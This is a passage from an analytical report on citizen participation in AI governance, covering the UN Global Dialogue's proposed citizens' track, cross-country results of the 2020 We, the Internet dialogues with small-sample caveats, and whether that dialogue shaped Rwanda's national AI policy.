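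CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) reports that the Dialogue drew more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 stakeholder organisations. Having organisations send delegates to Geneva is not the same as hearing from ordinary citizens, though, and even the organisations had trouble being heard. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions of civil society groups complained that there were few opportunities to talk directly with governments and that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented. They also asked the UN to help people from poorer countries get visas.

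Ordinary citizens featured mainly in events on the margins of the Dialogue. According to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN this week* (2026), campaigners launched a white paper at an official side event (a breakfast roundtable) and showed examples of public participation at an exhibition booth. On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended, they held a workshop on how to put the proposal into practice.

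The white paper calls for a citizens' track, a standing connection between public discussions of AI and the international meetings on it. In the version that Davies submitted to the UN, it would work roughly like this:

1. The Global Dialogue identifies questions that need wider public discussion.
2. Citizens' assemblies in different countries learn about these questions and discuss them.
3. Their conclusions go to the next Dialogue, in 2027, through agreed "docking points", such as a slot on the main agenda or a chance to comment on the agenda beforehand.
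4. The organisers track how the conclusions shaped the discussion and report back to the public.

Davies also wants a transnational assembly alongside the national and local ones. One model is a recent global assembly on climate, which chose 100 people by lottery and gave them more than 40 hours of learning. The American participants in 2020 had ninety minutes for AI. The longer format would do much more for people who feel they don't know enough to take part. But 100 people can't represent every country, and local assemblies would still depend on who is willing to come.

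A public discussion's connection to a real decision may matter more than its format. Davies describes a 2025 project in England in which more than 1,000 students discussed AI in schools, leading to changes in government standards. The Department for Education had commissioned the project and had a document it could change in response. The Global Dialogue makes no binding decisions, which limits what a docking point there could achieve.

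We, the Internet shows that partners in dozens of countries can hold a similar discussion of modest length, and that governments and companies will praise it afterwards. It does not support the stronger claim Davies makes in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, that public participation can break gridlock between governments and companies.

The Swiss government earlier backed We, the Internet and has now helped to fund the early work on the citizens' track. The campaigners are also aiming at the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. The duty to report back would be the clearest improvement on 2020, because UNESCO would have had to tell the participants what it had done with their answers.

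## How far the answers differed between countries

When Missions Publiques published its preliminary results after the 2020 Internet Governance Forum, it had not yet analysed them by region or country. The worldwide figures on AI that Vergne presented later also combined all participants' answers. Much of the evidence on national differences therefore comes from the partners who ran the dialogues. The findings from Fiji and Spain cover AI itself, while those from Italy, Ireland and Brazil are mostly about data, education or the Internet in general.

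### Fiji and the worldwide results

Fiji's results can be compared most closely with the worldwide results, because Prasad and colleagues published answers to some of the same questions. The table gives the share of answers in which participants saw more opportunity than threat in each subject. It also includes one figure from Brazil, discussed below.

| Subject | Fiji | All countries | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
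| AI | 20.2% | about 30% | – |
| Data | 46% | 25% | – |
| The Internet as a whole | 20.2% before the day, 26.3% after | – | over 55% |

Fijians were less hopeful than average about AI but much more hopeful about data, so they weren't consistently optimistic or pessimistic about technology. Their hope about data is a little surprising, given how many of them distrusted the companies that collect it.

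The difference on AI could be close to zero. If the roughly 94 Fijians who answered had been a random sample, the true share in Fiji could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%, and the worldwide figure is also only approximate. The gap on data is too large to explain by chance.

On some other questions, Fijians agreed with participants elsewhere. They had the most confidence in researchers, who also got the most support worldwide for a role in decisions about the Internet. When they compared five ways of thinking about data, 45.8% chose the view that data reflects a person and should come with human rights, which was also the favourite overall.

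Prasad and colleagues also report that 40.4% "absolutely" agreed that the United Nations should take care of the Internet. They call this a majority, but it is less than half. Another figure, 45.5%, is for those who agreed that national governments and the technical community should do so. This seems to be a milder answer on the same scale, so the two percentages don't establish which body Fijians preferred. The question was also about the Internet, not AI.

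### Spain and the problem of small samples

According to Platoniq's report on the dialogue in Spain, 61 of the 114 people who registered took part. They discussed AI on only one day. They feared that people seeking profit and power would direct the technology, that it would discriminate and that they themselves would lose control. They favoured regulation and wanted public bodies to take the lead.

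These fears are similar to those Fijians expressed, and the first was also the strongest fear worldwide. However, the organisers had written the fearful statements in advance, and participants everywhere reacted to the same ones. The similarity therefore suggests that the statements made sense to people in Spain and Fiji, but not that both groups would have thought of the same dangers unprompted.

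Spanish participants also trusted local bodies more than international ones. This is another reason to doubt that the worldwide preference for global decisions on AI reflects trust in global institutions.

The percentages from Spain also suggest that few people answered. Three of them are 78.9%, 10.5% and 36.8%, which match 15, 2 and 7 people out of 19. The organisers did not state this sample size. Groups of 38 or 57 would also fit, but only if all three counts happened to be multiples of two or three respectively, which would be quite a coincidence. A group of 19 is plausible because AI was the subject on only one day.

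With 19 people, a single person changes a result by more than five percentage points. The uncertainty is larger still when the 19 have to stand for a country. One way to express it is a 95% Wilson interval, a method that works reasonably well for small samples. It gives the range of shares in the whole population that would be compatible with the answers, assuming that the organisers had picked people at random:

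| Answers | Published share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 19 | 78.9% | 57% to 91% |
| 7 of 19 | 36.8% | 19% to 59% |
| 2 of 19 | 10.5% | 3% to 31% |

A result of nearly 80% might mean that a narrow majority of the population holds the view or that almost everyone does, and even a result of 37% might reflect a majority view.

The interval is also calculated as if participants had been selected at random, but they chose to register, and almost half of those who registered did not take part. If people who distrusted technology companies were more likely to spend an evening or a Saturday on the discussion, the true share could be outside the interval. Adding more participants of the same kind would narrow the interval without correcting this bias.

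The nineteen people in the Spanish discussion could raise a worry that policymakers had overlooked, or explain why someone would want a public body in charge, but there were too few of them to measure how common that view is in Spain.

### Italy, Ireland and Brazil

The Italian findings relate most closely to AI, although they come from a discussion about data. In the Internet Governance Forum's *OF16 Internet Governance with and for the Citizens* (2020), the moderator, Cassa, reported that several participants wanted more transparency about how data is used and how it is collected, particularly by social platforms and AI tools. They also asked for EU data protection law to cover AI.

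Some Italian participants thought a central agency could hold the information that identifies a person, but that more sensitive data should belong to the people it describes or not be collected at all. This distinction is more specific than a general fear about data, and a legislator could act on it. However, Cassa gave no percentages, so it is unclear whether most participants held these views or only a few.

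In Ireland, the main proposal was to include digital topics in the curriculum from primary school onwards, since university seemed late to start learning about them. Stephen McCarthy, who organised the Irish dialogue, described the proposal to the Internet Governance Forum (2021) when asked how to teach people their rights online. Such lessons could cover AI, but the proposal was not specifically about it.

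The most striking national figure came from Raquel Gatto of the Internet Society in Brazil, who told the 2020 forum that "over 55" there saw the Internet as more an opportunity than a threat. The captions have no percent sign, but she was comparing shares, so she almost certainly meant a percentage. Her figure is about twice Fiji's at the end of the day and nearly three times Fiji's at the start.

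Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. Even if only 50 Brazilians had answered, their interval would run from about 41% to 68%, while the Fijian interval after the discussion would end at about 36%. Gatto thought the result probably reflected a cultural difference. It could also partly reflect how the dialogues were run, since the Brazilian one was entirely online and the Fijian one was face to face, and the organisers in the two countries recruited people in different ways.

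The Brazilian result is also weak evidence of how Brazilians felt about AI. Fijians gave very different answers about AI and data on the same day, so Brazilians who were hopeful about the Internet may not have felt the same about AI.

### Why the countries can't be ranked

The dialogue was held in more than 70 places, but its samples were too small to rank countries reliably from the most hopeful about AI to the most fearful, even if everything else had gone perfectly. If two countries each had 100 randomly chosen participants, their results on a question that divides people evenly would have to differ by about 14 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. With 25 participants in each, as in Ireland, the difference would have to be about 28 points.

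The more countries are compared, the more differences appear by chance. Seventy countries form 2,415 pairs. Even if people everywhere held identical opinions, about 120 of those pairs would show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% threshold.

Recruitment is the more serious obstacle, because larger samples wouldn't solve it. Each partner recruited its own participants. In Fiji, 42 of the 98 who answered a question about shopping had never bought or sold anything online. In a note on a follow-up, Missions Publiques describes a dialogue in a Rohingya refugee camp on the border between Myanmar and Bangladesh. Including people such exercises normally ignore was one of the project's achievements, but differences between answers from a refugee camp and those from university students elsewhere shouldn't be attributed to nationality.

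Discussion conditions varied as well. Missions Publiques reports that some dialogues lasted two days. It also reports that some people took part from home, while others travelled for up to three hours or held their discussion outdoors in the rain. In Fiji, the written material was in English, although some facilitators also spoke iTaukei, Fiji Hindi or Rotuman. Discussing a subject as unfamiliar as AI in a second language could easily make people more hesitant.

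The sessions also differed between countries, partly because partners could add their own. Fiji chose a session on cybersecurity awareness, and Rwanda's organisers planned to extend the AI session. Participants who hear more about AI, or hear about it through local examples, may well answer the same questionnaire differently.

Grouping countries by region would reduce the problem of small samples. Each UN regional group had at least 600 participants, enough for a margin of error of about four percentage points if they had been a random sample. But the regional results would depend heavily on which countries joined and how many people each one recruited. By the published shares, Asia-Pacific had about 1,100 participants. Fiji, with fewer than a million inhabitants, would account for about 9% of them, and Pakistan's 200 participants for another 18%.

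Differences between countries are still useful for finding questions to investigate. A follow-up study could run the same AI session in Brazil and Fiji, recruit participants in the same way and check whether the gap remains. Weighting the existing answers by age and education would also help a little.

### Did the dialogue shape Rwanda's AI policy?

Missions Publiques claims that its project "played a pivotal role" in shaping Rwanda's national AI policy. This is the most concrete effect on AI policy that it claims for any national dialogue, and at least part of the claim can be checked against Rwandan documents.

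Missions Publiques' *In Rwanda, the Citizens' Dialogue is part of IGF 2020* (2020) is an interview with the Rwandan organisers, the Innovation for Policy Foundation (i4Policy), before the event. i4Policy expected 105 participants across the country, in 21 groups of five connected through Zoom. It had arranged to add local content to the AI session with FAIR Forward, a programme of the German development agency GIZ, and The Future Society, a non-profit that advises on AI. Both were helping the government write its AI policy. If the session went as planned, people working on the policy would have had easy access to what citizens said.

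Rwanda's government had started work on its AI policy before the citizens met. The Internet Governance Forum's *AI Commons for Humanity* (2020) reports that the government engaged The Future Society to support this work in 2020–2021. The report of the Rwanda Internet Governance Forum (2020), held on 30 September, also describes the work as under way. The dialogue could therefore have influenced the policy's content, but not the government's decision to write it.

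The organisers had said that the national forum would last two days, with the first day and a half reserved for citizens, and Vergne later repeated that the citizens' dialogue had been part of it. But the forum's own report covers a single day of expert panels, with 95 people on Zoom and 378 on YouTube. It lists i4Policy among those present but does not mention a citizens' dialogue. The dialogue may have taken place on other days and been left out of the report, but that would not suggest that the citizens' views were central to the forum.

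Rwanda's government approved its national AI policy in April 2023, according to the International Science Council (2026). *The National AI Policy* (Ministry of ICT and Innovation, 2023) lists the ministry and the national utilities regulator as its developers and credits GIZ FAIR Forward, The Future Society and the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution with support. It describes a consultation with more than 120 participants in eight workshops, along with eight stakeholder surveys and some interviews. It does not mention We, the Internet or i4Policy.

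It seems unlikely that all 105 citizens were among those 120 people, because that would have left only about fifteen others across the eight workshops for a policy that covers health care, banking, transport and agriculture. A few of the citizens may have taken part, or the organisers may have passed on a summary. The published document also condenses a longer implementation plan, so the lack of a credit does not prove that the dialogue had no influence.

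Participants would probably have liked parts of Rwanda's policy, which includes a public awareness campaign on AI, lessons on AI in primary and secondary schools, and an annual forum where industry and society can comment on the ethical guidelines. But the similarity between the policy and participants' views is poor evidence that they influenced it. Irish participants also wanted digital topics taught from primary school, and they presumably had no influence on Rwanda's curriculum. Better evidence would be a proposal from the Rwandan citizens that was absent from an early draft of the policy and appeared in a later one.

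The wording of the claim is another reason for doubt. The 2023 note says that the project helped shape the AI policy, "incorporating locally relevant content". In the 2020 interview, almost the same phrase describes what the organisers planned to add to the discussion session. The note also claims Rwanda's Startup Act as a success, and its description closely follows what the interview said the law was meant to achieve. Missions Publiques seems to have presented plans as results without adding evidence of what happened in between.

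The dialogue may well have contributed to the policy, given who helped prepare the AI session, but "pivotal" is much too strong for what the Rwandan documents support.
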